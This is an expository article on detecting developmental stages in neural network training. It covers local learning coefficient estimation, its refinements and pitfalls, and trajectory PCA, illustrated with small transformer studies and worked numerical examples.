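# Function-space trajectories and susceptibilities as signals of developmental stages in neural network training

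## Training stages and why researchers look for them

A developmental stage is a stretch of training in which one kind of change dominates. A small language model may spend its first few hundred steps learning which words commonly follow which, and only thousands of steps later learn to repeat a phrase from earlier in the same text. Researchers look for such stages because they hope a network's history will help explain the finished network, roughly as embryology helps explain anatomy. The model's average error, the usual record of training, often falls smoothly through these changes, so researchers need other measurements to find them.

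### The parts of a training run

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce the network's error, called the loss. Each step uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, to find a direction in which the loss falls. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that token. Training loss is the loss on the examples the model learns from, and test loss is the loss on examples held back from training.

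A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one training step. Published models now come with many checkpoints. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence saves one at least every 1,000 steps, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) uses a model for which the institute released 267 checkpoints.

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each head has its own weights, so researchers can study it as a separate component. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to improve its predictions, with no change to its weights. An n-gram is a run of n tokens (a bigram is a run of two), and a model that has learned common n-grams can predict well from the last few tokens alone. An induction head applies a more general rule. When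 the text contains A B and later A again, it finds the earlier A and raises the probability of B, even if that pair never appeared in training. It usually depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came before. Together, the two kinds of head form the induction circuit. A circuit is a group of components that jointly carry out one computation.

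### What counts as a stage

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified stages in the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. They set the boundaries between stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how complex a model is near its current weights, and then looked for changes in behaviour and structure within each stage.

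| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and learns common 3- and 4-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change known |

The stages overlap more than a table can show. The heads that later form the induction circuit begin passing information to one another during LM2, before this is visible in their attention patterns. "Dominates" is the right verb in the definition because other changes occur during the same stage.

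A stage also doesn't have to be sudden. Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes in larger models to be gradual, with brief pauses between them. Behaviour and internal structure can also change at different speeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later abruptly starts to get unseen examples right. The circuit that generalises grows steadily in between. In controlled settings, many heads pick up induction-like behaviour gradually, and only their summed effect looks like a jump.

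The boundaries in the table are where the LLC curve flattens out when plotted against the logarithm of training time, not where the gradient is almost zero. In some simple networks, training does slow down near such low-gradient points, and each slowdown makes a natural boundary, but the gradients of language models stay well away from zero. How finely anyone can place a boundary on the LLC curve depends on the spacing of the checkpoints and the precision of the estimates.

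Much of the literature calls these events phase transitions, a term that has caused confusion. In the comments on *Announcing Timaeus*, the 2023 post that launched the research organisation behind much of this work, a reader asked writers to make clear whether they mean an S-shaped loss curve or the stricter physics definition. The respondent distinguished a change during one training run from a shift in a probability distribution over weights as the amount of data grows, and conceded that the link between them is not obvious. The term "stage" does not imply either meaning.

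### The case for dating a structure

Even a small network has too many parts for anyone to examine them all at every point in training. The 160-million-weight model in Pythia, a family of open language models, has 144 attention heads and 154 public checkpoints. That makes more than 22,000 combinations of head and checkpoint, without counting interactions between heads. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) argued that detecting a structural change and tracing it to a subset of the weights would show researchers "when and where to look" with other tools. By the same logic, Barez and colleagues argued that once researchers have narrowed a change down to a window of training, the components that changed in that window are the candidates for the mechanism.

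Jesse Hoogland made a bolder version of the argument in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He argued that cells in an embryo reach their final types through a series of splits, and that because there are far fewer splits than final types, understanding the splits is enough to understand the whole process. This is true along a single lineage, where ten two-way splits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 types. But a complete tree with 1,024 end points has 1,023 splits, so there is much less to understand only if many branches share the same kind of split. Nobody has shown how far this is the case in neural networks.

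Better evidence that studying only the finished network can mislead comes from *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which followed Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. At step 2,000 the 160-million-weight model preferred the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, well below chance, although its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. At that low point, a set of attention heads was copying the repeated name into the prediction, and the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. A researcher with only the final checkpoint would find the suppressing head and have no reason to suspect the earlier copying phase. Dahiya and Blondin found that phase by testing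 one chosen task at many checkpoints. Their result supports looking at intermediate checkpoints, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose stage detector would have picked out the right ones.

Knowing when a change happens during training can also support claims about its cause. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that a single layer could form an induction circuit. One-layer models then acquired an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the change came earlier. Switching off an attention head in the final model could not have shown that forming the circuit produces the ability.

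Safety researchers look for training stages to help forecast what a model will be able to do. If a capability can appear within a short period of further training, testing an intermediate checkpoint gives limited assurance about the final model.

### The doubts

A boundary shows when a change happened, but not what changed. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to interpret what happened once a boundary is detected. Their table lists a fall in the LLC during LM3, which points to a simpler model, but they can only suggest that an interaction between heads may be responsible. For LM5 they found nothing to report. Barez and colleagues add that locating a jump in a coarse measurement does not identify the components behind it, and that a study of individual components may correctly find only gradual change.

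Finer measurements partly answer this question. By restricting the LLC to the weights of one head, Wang and colleagues found a circuit that nobody had described before. It handles common token sequences whose members need not be adjacent, and they did not have to specify in advance what kind of head they were looking for. Barez and colleagues, who discuss this work, note that the estimates require a lot of computation and that the approach has so far been used only on toy models. They describe nearly all the evidence as retrospective, because researchers match a signal to events after training and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

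The proponents were frank about how the programme could fail. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists four possibilities:

- Too few important structures may form in distinct transitions.
- Transitions may be so frequent that no one can sort them.
- Each may involve most of the network, so that the interpreter has to start again every time.
- The structures may be too isolated from one another to add up to an account of the whole model.

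In *Announcing Timaeus*, the founders wrote that the strongest critique they knew of was that it was unclear how common transitions are and whether they are a good target for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. In a later review of its work in 2024, Timaeus reported that its predictions had held in small models but acknowledged that this did not yet show a benefit for safety.

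That last doubt is harder to resolve, because better detection would not address it. A model that learns to match brackets and a model that learns to deceive its users might both produce a clear boundary between stages, and the boundary alone would not distinguish them. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the 2023 post, questioned its emphasis for a different reason. Singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics from which the LLC comes, might explain why networks perform well on unseen data whether or not they pass through transitions, and Kosoy would have focused on that question.

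### Two ideas behind the measurements

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a way of drawing data that have too many dimensions to draw. Suppose someone measures the height and arm span of a hundred people and plots each person as a dot. The dots form a narrow diagonal cloud, because tall people tend to have long arms. PCA finds the line through the middle of the cloud along which the dots spread out most. This is the first principal component, and here it amounts to overall size. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and it separates people whose arms are long for their height from people whose arms are short. In symbols, for points x₁, …, x_T with mean x̄, the first component is the vector u of length 1 that maximises

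Σₜ (u · (xₜ − x̄))²,

and u · (xₜ − x̄) is the score of point t, its coordinate along the component.

Principal component analysis (PCA) isn't needed to plot two measurements per person, but when each point has ten thousand numbers, a few components may capture most of the spread and can be plotted. To study training, researchers can treat each checkpoint as a point whose coordinates are the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Joining these points in order traces a path through function space, where a model's position depends on its outputs rather than its weights. PCA ranks directions only by how much the points spread along them, so a large component need not mean anything.

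The other idea is to replace a single checkpoint with a cloud of models around it. Picture the loss as the height of a landscape and the checkpoint's weights w* as a spot on the ground. Every other setting of the weights w then receives a probability, which is high if the ground there is low and the spot is near:

p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² }.

Here Lₙ(w) is the loss on n examples, β sets how heavily the loss counts, and γ sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around the checkpoint. This distribution is called the localised posterior. It has too many dimensions to compute directly, so researchers sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps with added noise.

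The shape of the cloud carries information about the network. For example, if a neuron always outputs zero, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the loss, so the cloud extends far in those directions. If most of a network's weights need precise values, the cloud is narrow in most directions.

Actual training follows one path rather than sampling from this distribution. Researchers treat the neighbourhoods along that path as if they belonged to a Bayesian model, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites several recent studies to support this approach. Hoogland acknowledges in a talk that the substitution leaves a gap in the theory, and Kosoy considers the missing link between Bayesian inference and ordinary training one of the theory's two main gaps.

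### Four measurements

Researchers can apply each of the following to a series of checkpoints.

- The loss curve takes each checkpoint and a set of examples, and gives one number per checkpoint, the average error.
- The LLC curve takes each checkpoint, a set of examples and samples from the localised posterior, and gives one number per checkpoint, which is lower when many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.
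- Trajectory PCA, also known as essential dynamics, takes the outputs of all the checkpoints on the same inputs and gives a path in a few dimensions, whose turning points are possible boundaries between stages.
- Susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structural Inference*, take a checkpoint, a component such as one attention head and a slight shift in the data (a little more computer code, say, or extra weight on one token in one context), and give a signed number for the response of that component, which Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, define as the derivative of an average over the posterior.

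## What loss curves miss and what learning-coefficient curves add

A language model's loss is an average over every token in the evaluation text, so a change that affects few tokens barely moves it. If a model learns a skill that lowers the loss by 1.0 on one token in fifty, the average falls by 0.02. The model is usually improving on other tokens at the same time, so on an ordinary plot this drop is hard to distinguish from the overall decline. When the model learns many such skills at overlapping times, the loss curve is smooth even if the model learns each one abruptly.

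### When plateaus in the loss mark stages

Some loss curves do fall in visible steps. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) worked out the whole course of training for a simple transformer and explained the steps in its loss curve. The model has one layer and one attention head, without the nonlinear function that attention normally applies. Each prompt contains example pairs (x, y) related by y = Wx, where the matrix W differs from task to task. The model must infer the relation from the examples and apply it to a new x.

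The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Write s for their variance along one direction. Mainali and Teixeira assume that the inputs and all the tasks share the same set of directions, which lets the model learn each direction independently of the rest. The strength a with which it has learned a direction then obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(1 − a/a∞), with τ = 1/(ηPs²),

where η is the learning rate, P is the number of tasks and a∞ is the final strength. The solution is an S-shaped curve. From a small start, a stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off. Because τ depends on s², a direction with a tenth of the variance takes roughly a hundred times as long to learn. The loss sits on a plateau while the model has finished one direction and barely begun the next.

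The same solution implies that the steps can vanish when the variances are close together, because the S-curves overlap and the loss falls smoothly. Later steps are also smaller. With long prompts, learning a direction lowers the loss by about s/2, so a direction that takes a hundred times as long to learn lowers it by only a tenth as much. Ordinary text probably contains very many patterns with closely spaced frequencies, which would make the steps overlap.

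Researchers can recover some of the lost detail by splitting the loss by kind of token. Hoogland and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The loss at the later token fell relative to the earlier one during LM4, the stage in which induction heads form. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that the formation of induction heads is also easier to see in the loss on computer code, where repeated patterns are frequent. When they scored the model against the outputs of a one-layer transformer instead of real text, the earlier stage of learning common token sequences was easier to see. But both groups chose these splits after other researchers had described induction heads and the behavior of shallower models. Splitting the loss therefore works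 well for confirming a stage that researchers already suspect, but it is a poor way to discover new ones.

### What the learning coefficient counts

Computing an LLC curve takes no prior guess about which tokens matter. The coefficient measures how fast the set of good weight settings shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Take a minimum w* of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε goes to zero,

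V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

and the exponent λ is the LLC. The number m is 1 in all the examples below.

With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. With the loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the region extends about ε^(1/4) in each direction, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. Halving ε halves the first area but leaves about 71% of the second.

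| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 |

If the loss is quadratic in all d independent directions around a minimum, the LLC is d/2. Each unused weight lowers the LLC by 1/2, and each weight that affects the loss through its fourth power instead of its square lowers it by 1/4. This is why people sometimes describe the LLC as an effective parameter count.

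The LLC does not depend on steepness. The loss 100w₁² + w₂² also has an LLC of 1, because the factor of 100 changes c but not the exponent. Measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, do depend on the factor of 100, but they cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table, where every second derivative at the minimum is zero.

### Estimating it at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights. The standard estimator works from the localised posterior, the cloud of low-loss models around a checkpoint:

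λ̂(w*) = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*) ).

Here E is the average over the cloud, so the estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss in the cloud and the loss at the checkpoint.

The toy cases show why this recovers an exponent, if we ignore the pull towards the checkpoint. Along a direction where the loss is w², the cloud has density proportional to exp(−nβw²), a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average excess loss is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. Along a direction where the loss is w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. The totals in the table are therefore 1 for two w² directions and 1/2 for two w⁴ directions.

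For a real network, the samples come from SGLD. Each chain starts at the checkpoint, and each step uses the loss on a small batch. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of their language model and averaged the losses along the way. The theory recommends β = 1/log n, but with a large dataset this forces the steps to be so small that the gradient dominates the noise, so they replaced n with the batch size m and used nβ = m/log m, which is 21.7 for batches of 100. They also used the same random noise and batch order at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape.

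### From a curve to a list of stages

The reason for looking at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the score of a region of weights around a minimum w* is approximately

Fₙ = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n,

and the learner's probability concentrates on the region with the lowest score. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A and an LLC that is 5 higher. B has the lower score once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, which happens at about 4,200 examples. Around that point the probability moves from A to B, and both the loss and the LLC change. Between such moves the LLC stays level. Hoogland and colleagues carried this picture over to ordinary training by analogy and took the level places in the LLC curve as boundaries between stages.

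Their search is automatic once they have fixed its settings. They fit a lightly smoothed curve to the LLC estimates with a Gaussian process, a standard method for drawing smooth curves through noisy points. Then they compute the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. Peaks and troughs are easy to find because the slope crosses zero there. Where the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never quite reach zero, so they accept a point if the slope there is locally smallest and below a chosen tolerance.

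Using log time matters mainly for this second kind of boundary. The slope against log t equals t times the slope against t, so if one is exactly zero, so is the other. But a slope that is only close to zero can fall within the tolerance on one scale and outside it on the other.

### Two sequences of stages

Hoogland and colleagues applied the search to two models: the 3-million-parameter language model with stages LM1 to LM5, and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression from its prompt. Each prompt contains pairs of an input x and a noisy value of t · x, where t is a random vector chosen for that prompt and not shown to the model. The model has to predict the value for each new input from the pairs before it.

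| Stage | Steps | Loss change | LLC change | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of positions, common 3- and 4-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
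| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | To predict about zero whatever the prompt |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context regression |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialisation to typical inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further specialisation |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

In the language model, the first two stages account for about 79% of the total drop in loss. LM4 accounts for only 9%, although it contains the development that interpretability researchers care about most. Separate tests link the stages to what the model learns. At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 of the best score that bigram frequencies allow. Setting the position information to zero had almost no effect on the loss until the end of LM1, then began to raise it.

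The regression model starts in a similar way. The hidden vectors average to zero, so a model that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero, and the regression model does roughly this by the end of LR1. The first two stage boundaries, at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, are also clearly visible in the loss. The LLC adds most in LR3 and LR4, which together lower the loss by only 0.12, less than 5% of the total decrease, while the LLC falls by about a third of its earlier rise.

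Over those steps the model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. The test loss did not show this decline because such inputs almost never occur in the test data. Many weights in the final layer normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network, also went to zero, and in LR4 the collapse spread to earlier layers. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, because once those weights are zero, changes to many other weights no longer affect the output.

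They repeated both experiments with five random seeds. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and all five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. LM5 split into further stages in three of the five runs, but the estimates are noisy that late in training, so the authors draw no conclusion from the split.

### How firm the boundaries are

According to the authors, the result of the search depends on the amount of smoothing, the choice of time scale and the tolerance, as well as the spacing of the checkpoints. The sampling settings also matter. When Wang and colleagues re-estimated the LLC of the same language model on a range of datasets, they raised nβ from 23 to 30. On some datasets the dip that marks LM3 moved from 6,500–8,500 steps to 5,500–8,000, and on others it flattened out. They think the change in nβ is a more likely cause than the datasets. A shift of 1,000 steps is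 small relative to the whole run, but LM3 lasts only 2,000 steps. Comparisons of these boundaries with another signal, such as the turning points of trajectory PCA, should therefore allow for an error of about 1,000 steps.

### Refining the coefficient by component and by data

A single LLC for the whole model doesn't show which part changed. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the estimate in two ways. For a weight-refined LLC, they let the sampler move only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and hold all other weights fixed. For a data-refined LLC, they compute the loss on a different dataset, both while sampling and when averaging. They can also combine the two restrictions, for example to study how much one head's weights matter for predicting code.

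The weight-refined curves of the language model's 16 heads look alike early in training and then separate. A standard clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into groups that match their functions: two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads, and eleven heads that store multigrams (common token sequences that may have gaps). This match is a little less impressive than it sounds, because every head that didn't fit another category was labelled a multigram head. Among the multigram heads, a higher final value correlated with more memorised sequences (r² was about 0.8 in each layer). In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule such as induction or bracket matching had lower values.

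The two induction heads finished training with nearly identical weight-refined LLCs, but one had a clearly higher value when the LLC was measured on code from GitHub. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and found that the tokens whose predictions worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters. The curves on code also showed that the two heads formed several thousand steps apart, although the whole-model LLC shows a single stage for the formation of induction heads.

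The discovery of the multigram circuit began with the observation that the two-layer model stops behaving like a one-layer model around LM3. Wang and colleagues supposed that heads in different layers were starting to work together to predict complicated sequences, and that they might have to stop predicting some simple ones as a result. To test this, they used the outputs of a one-layer transformer as data containing only the simple sequences. From about LM3 onwards, the refined LLCs on this data fell relative to their values on ordinary text. The fall was especially large in the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because disabling those heads had hurt multigram prediction throughout training.

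Three further checks supported the idea that these heads had changed jobs:

- At step 8,500 one of them helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training it mattered most for closing brackets and quotation marks, the speciality of one second-layer head.
- Wang and colleagues disrupted only the signals that the first-layer multigram heads send to that second-layer head. The loss on nested brackets rose, starting at about the time the LLC curves had suggested. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end.
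- A measure of how much each second-layer head reads from the first-layer heads' output increased for all the multigram pairs together during LM4.

The refined LLC provided the first clue in this case, but most of the evidence came from the interventions. Choosing the one-layer model as a source of data also required an informed guess. Refinement gives finer detail than the whole-model curve but requires more prior knowledge of what to look for.

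### Estimates away from a minimum

The definition of the LLC assumes that w* is a local minimum, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that most checkpoints in the middle of training are not. They call it surprising that the estimator works at these checkpoints, since one would expect the sampler to move away towards lower loss. They report stable estimates throughout training when γ, which sets the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint, is large enough.

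Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, worked out what happens on a pure slope. If the loss near the checkpoint is a straight incline with gradient g, the centre of the cloud slides downhill until the pull balances the push, and the estimate comes out as

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

A local learning coefficient (LLC) cannot be negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks that learn to satisfy physical equations, treats a negative estimate as a sign that the sampler found a sizeable region with lower loss than the checkpoint, and therefore that the checkpoint is not a minimum.

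Cai's formula explains why a large γ helps, since the error shrinks in proportion as γ grows. But a strongly localised estimate also depends partly on steepness, which does not affect the true LLC. With the pull included, a quadratic direction whose second derivative is k contributes ½ · nβk/(nβk + γ) to the estimate instead of ½. The language-model settings were nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, so a direction with k of about 4.6 contributes 1/4, the same as a fourth-power direction would without the pull.

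The LLC tracks changes that Hessian-based measures of curvature miss. In the regression model, two Hessian measures missed three of the four stage boundaries, and from about step 20,000 they fell while the LLC was still rising. In the language model, Wang and colleagues found that the Hessian trace, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight, detected the ends of LM1 and LM3 but not the boundary between LM2 and LM3.

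A more troubling result in Cai's paper concerns the reference loss, which the estimator subtracts. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits, sampled around each checkpoint, and used the same samples to compute three versions of the estimate that differed only in the reference loss.

| Reference loss | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the checkpoint (the usual choice) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
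| Lowest along the sampled path | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest found around the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

The usual version is negative for the first eight epochs and rises throughout, so a reader would conclude that the network grew more complex. The other two fall throughout, which would lead a reader to the opposite conclusion. Cai proposes using the variance of the loss across the cloud, which needs no reference loss, and subtracting the noise from evaluating on small batches. In all five runs, this measure fell to a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose again. But a slope also inflates the variance, and Cai does not present the result as an LLC.

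All of this comes from one kind of small image classifier, so it doesn't overturn the transformer results, but it does suggest one reason to treat them with caution. As the gradient shrinks during training, the negative term in Cai's formula shrinks too, which raises the estimate even if nothing else has changed. This could explain part of the early rise in LM1 and LR1. The falls in LR3 and LR4 are harder to explain this way, because a shrinking gradient pushes the estimate up.

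Mid-training estimates may also have a better justification now than in 2024. Hoogland and colleagues speculated that the estimator might be measuring the LLC of a different loss, one that has a critical point at the current checkpoint. Consistent with this idea, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that if replacing the data distribution with a modified one hardly changes the gradients near the checkpoint, then a sampler using the modified data stays close to one using the real data. A half-trained model might be near a minimum for a simplified version of its data that omits the patterns it has not yet learned, and the estimate would then describe that minimum. However, the theorem assumes that the gradients hardly change, and someone would have to check this for each model.

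### Whether the sampler gets the right answer

SGLD can estimate the LLC incorrectly even at an exact minimum. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers, including SGLD, on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row and are among the few for which mathematicians can calculate the LLC exactly.

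Plain SGLD, the method behind the stage boundaries above, gave accurate average LLC estimates only at step sizes where a substantial fraction of the runs diverged. It consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked minima by LLC more accurately, and correct ranking matters more than absolute values for following changes over training.

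Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated weight-refined LLCs, whose true values are unknown, for heads in a four-layer language model. The SGLD variant gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the variant failed outright, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate number without warning.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the choice of nβ as a trade-off between bias and noise. A large value keeps the sampler close to the checkpoint and reduces bias, but the sampler moves less and the estimates become noisier. A value that is too small lets the sampler cross into the neighbourhood of a different minimum. Researchers usually choose nβ and the other sampler settings with a calibration sweep, trying many combinations and picking a region where the estimate is stable. For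 transformers trained on in-context linear regression, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) chose γ = 0.01 this way, while Hoogland and colleagues used 13.3 for the same kind of task. LLC values from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even the shape of a curve is worth checking with a second run at different settings.

No theorem yet guarantees that the sampler converges under these conditions. The existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that even a deep linear network with more than one layer violates this assumption. They consider the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

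## Turning model outputs at successive checkpoints into a trajectory

Trajectory PCA requires only the outputs of every saved checkpoint on the same inputs, so it needs no sampler. It is also called essential dynamics, a term from protein research. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the method alongside the LLC to look for stage boundaries. That paper was the first version of the study that defined stages LM1 to LM5.

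### The procedure

1. Choose a set of inputs and keep it fixed.
2. Run the model at each of T checkpoints on these inputs, and write the outputs as one long list of N numbers.
3. Stack the lists as the rows of a matrix with T rows and N columns.
4. Subtract each column's mean, so that the cloud of checkpoints is centred on zero.
5. Find the leading principal components u₁, …, u_v.
6. Compute each checkpoint's PC scores, yₖ(t) = uₖ · (fₜ − f̄), where fₜ is the list of outputs at checkpoint t and f̄ is the mean list.
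7. Smooth the scores over time, then plot them against the training step or against one another.

The singular value decomposition handles steps 5 and 6 together by factorising the centred matrix as F = UΛVᵀ. The columns of V are the components, and the columns of UΛ are the scores. Component k accounts for a fraction λₖ²/Σⱼλⱼ² of the variance, where the λs are the diagonal entries of Λ. Hoogland and colleagues kept three components, which together accounted for 78% of the variance in both the language model and the regression model.

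The scores depend only on the distances between checkpoints in function space. Changing the weights without changing the recorded outputs doesn't move a checkpoint's point, but the freedom to make such changes lowers the LLC.

### Two inputs and five checkpoints

Suppose a network outputs one number for each of two inputs, and the right answers are 2 and 0. Its outputs start at (0, 0) and reach the target (2, 0) at the fifth checkpoint.

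| Checkpoint | Outputs | Squared error | First PC score | Second PC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 4 | −1.29 | −0.17 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | −0.24 | 0.19 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 4 | (1.8, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| 5 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | −0.43 |

The mean of the five points is (1.26, 0.34). The first component is roughly the direction (0.99, 0.13), so it mostly follows the answer on the first input. It accounts for about 86% of the variance, and its score rises from each checkpoint to the next. The second component, roughly (−0.13, 0.99), accounts for the other 14%. Its score rises until the third checkpoint and then falls, because the network starts to lower its answer on the second input there. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so another program might plot this peak as a trough.

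The total error does not show the reversal. The squared error on the second input goes 0, 0.25, 0.64, 0.16, 0, but the improvement on the first input is always large enough to offset the increases. Plotting the second input's error separately would also have revealed the reversal. With ten thousand outputs, though, someone would have to know which ones to plot, whereas PCA finds a direction of large variation without that information.

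The squared error in the table is the squared distance from each point on the path to the target, (2, 0). A squared-error loss curve shows only how far the network is from the target, while the path also shows the direction from which it approaches. Two networks can approach the target at the same rate along different paths.

The steady rise of the first score is typical. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* describes the first component of such data as a kind of development time, and in its models the first score followed the loss closely. Changes that don't show in the loss curve are therefore more likely to appear in the second or later components, which account for much less of the variance.

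### From proteins to transformers

*Essential Dynamics of Proteins* (Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen, 1993) analysed long computer simulations of the enzyme lysozyme, both in a vacuum and in water. A simulated protein has three coordinates for every atom, and all of them fluctuate. Amadei and colleagues found that most of the movement was along a few directions in this coordinate space, and they called the space spanned by those directions the essential subspace. In the remaining directions, the atoms moved only slightly around fixed positions, as if physically constrained.

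A later application, *Mechanism of Iron-Dependent Repressor (IdeR) Activation and DNA Binding*, shows how close the protein version is to the one for neural networks. Its authors took a snapshot every 10 picoseconds from the last 51 nanoseconds of each simulation, which gives about 5,100 snapshots. They lined up each snapshot with the average structure and computed how every pair of coordinates varies together:

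Cᵢⱼ = (1/S) Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − ⟨xᵢ⟩)(xⱼ(t) − ⟨xⱼ⟩),

where S is the number of snapshots and ⟨xᵢ⟩ is the average of coordinate i. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components. Replacing atom positions with model outputs, and snapshots with checkpoints, gives trajectory PCA.

The analogy is limited because a training run usually follows its path only once. Its largest component may therefore only reflect that the network ended up far from where it started. In a protein simulation, a large component can describe a repeated movement, since a folded protein may pass through similar shapes many times.

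In neuroscience, each moment of a recording is one point, and each coordinate of that point is the activity of one neuron. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* analyses several training runs together, using a version of the method adapted from work by Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan (2005) on populations of neurons during decision-making.

Olsson and colleagues brought the method to transformers in 2022, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They represented each checkpoint by a list of the model's losses on individual tokens, instead of its outputs, and used the same tokens at every checkpoint. Averaging each list would produce an ordinary loss curve, while applying PCA to the lists preserves information about which tokens improved together and which got worse. Their models had up to 13 billion parameters, which Hoogland and colleagues take as evidence that the method can be scaled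 up considerably.

### What the choices decide

PCA gives every recorded output the same weight, so the choice of inputs affects what counts as a large change. If the fixed set in the two-input example contained ten copies of the second input instead of one, the rise and fall of that answer would become the first component, with 69% of the variance. The steady improvement on the first input would become the second component, even though the network was the same. In a random sample of text, a skill that affects few tokens may fall in a component that nobody plots, much as it can disappear in the average loss.

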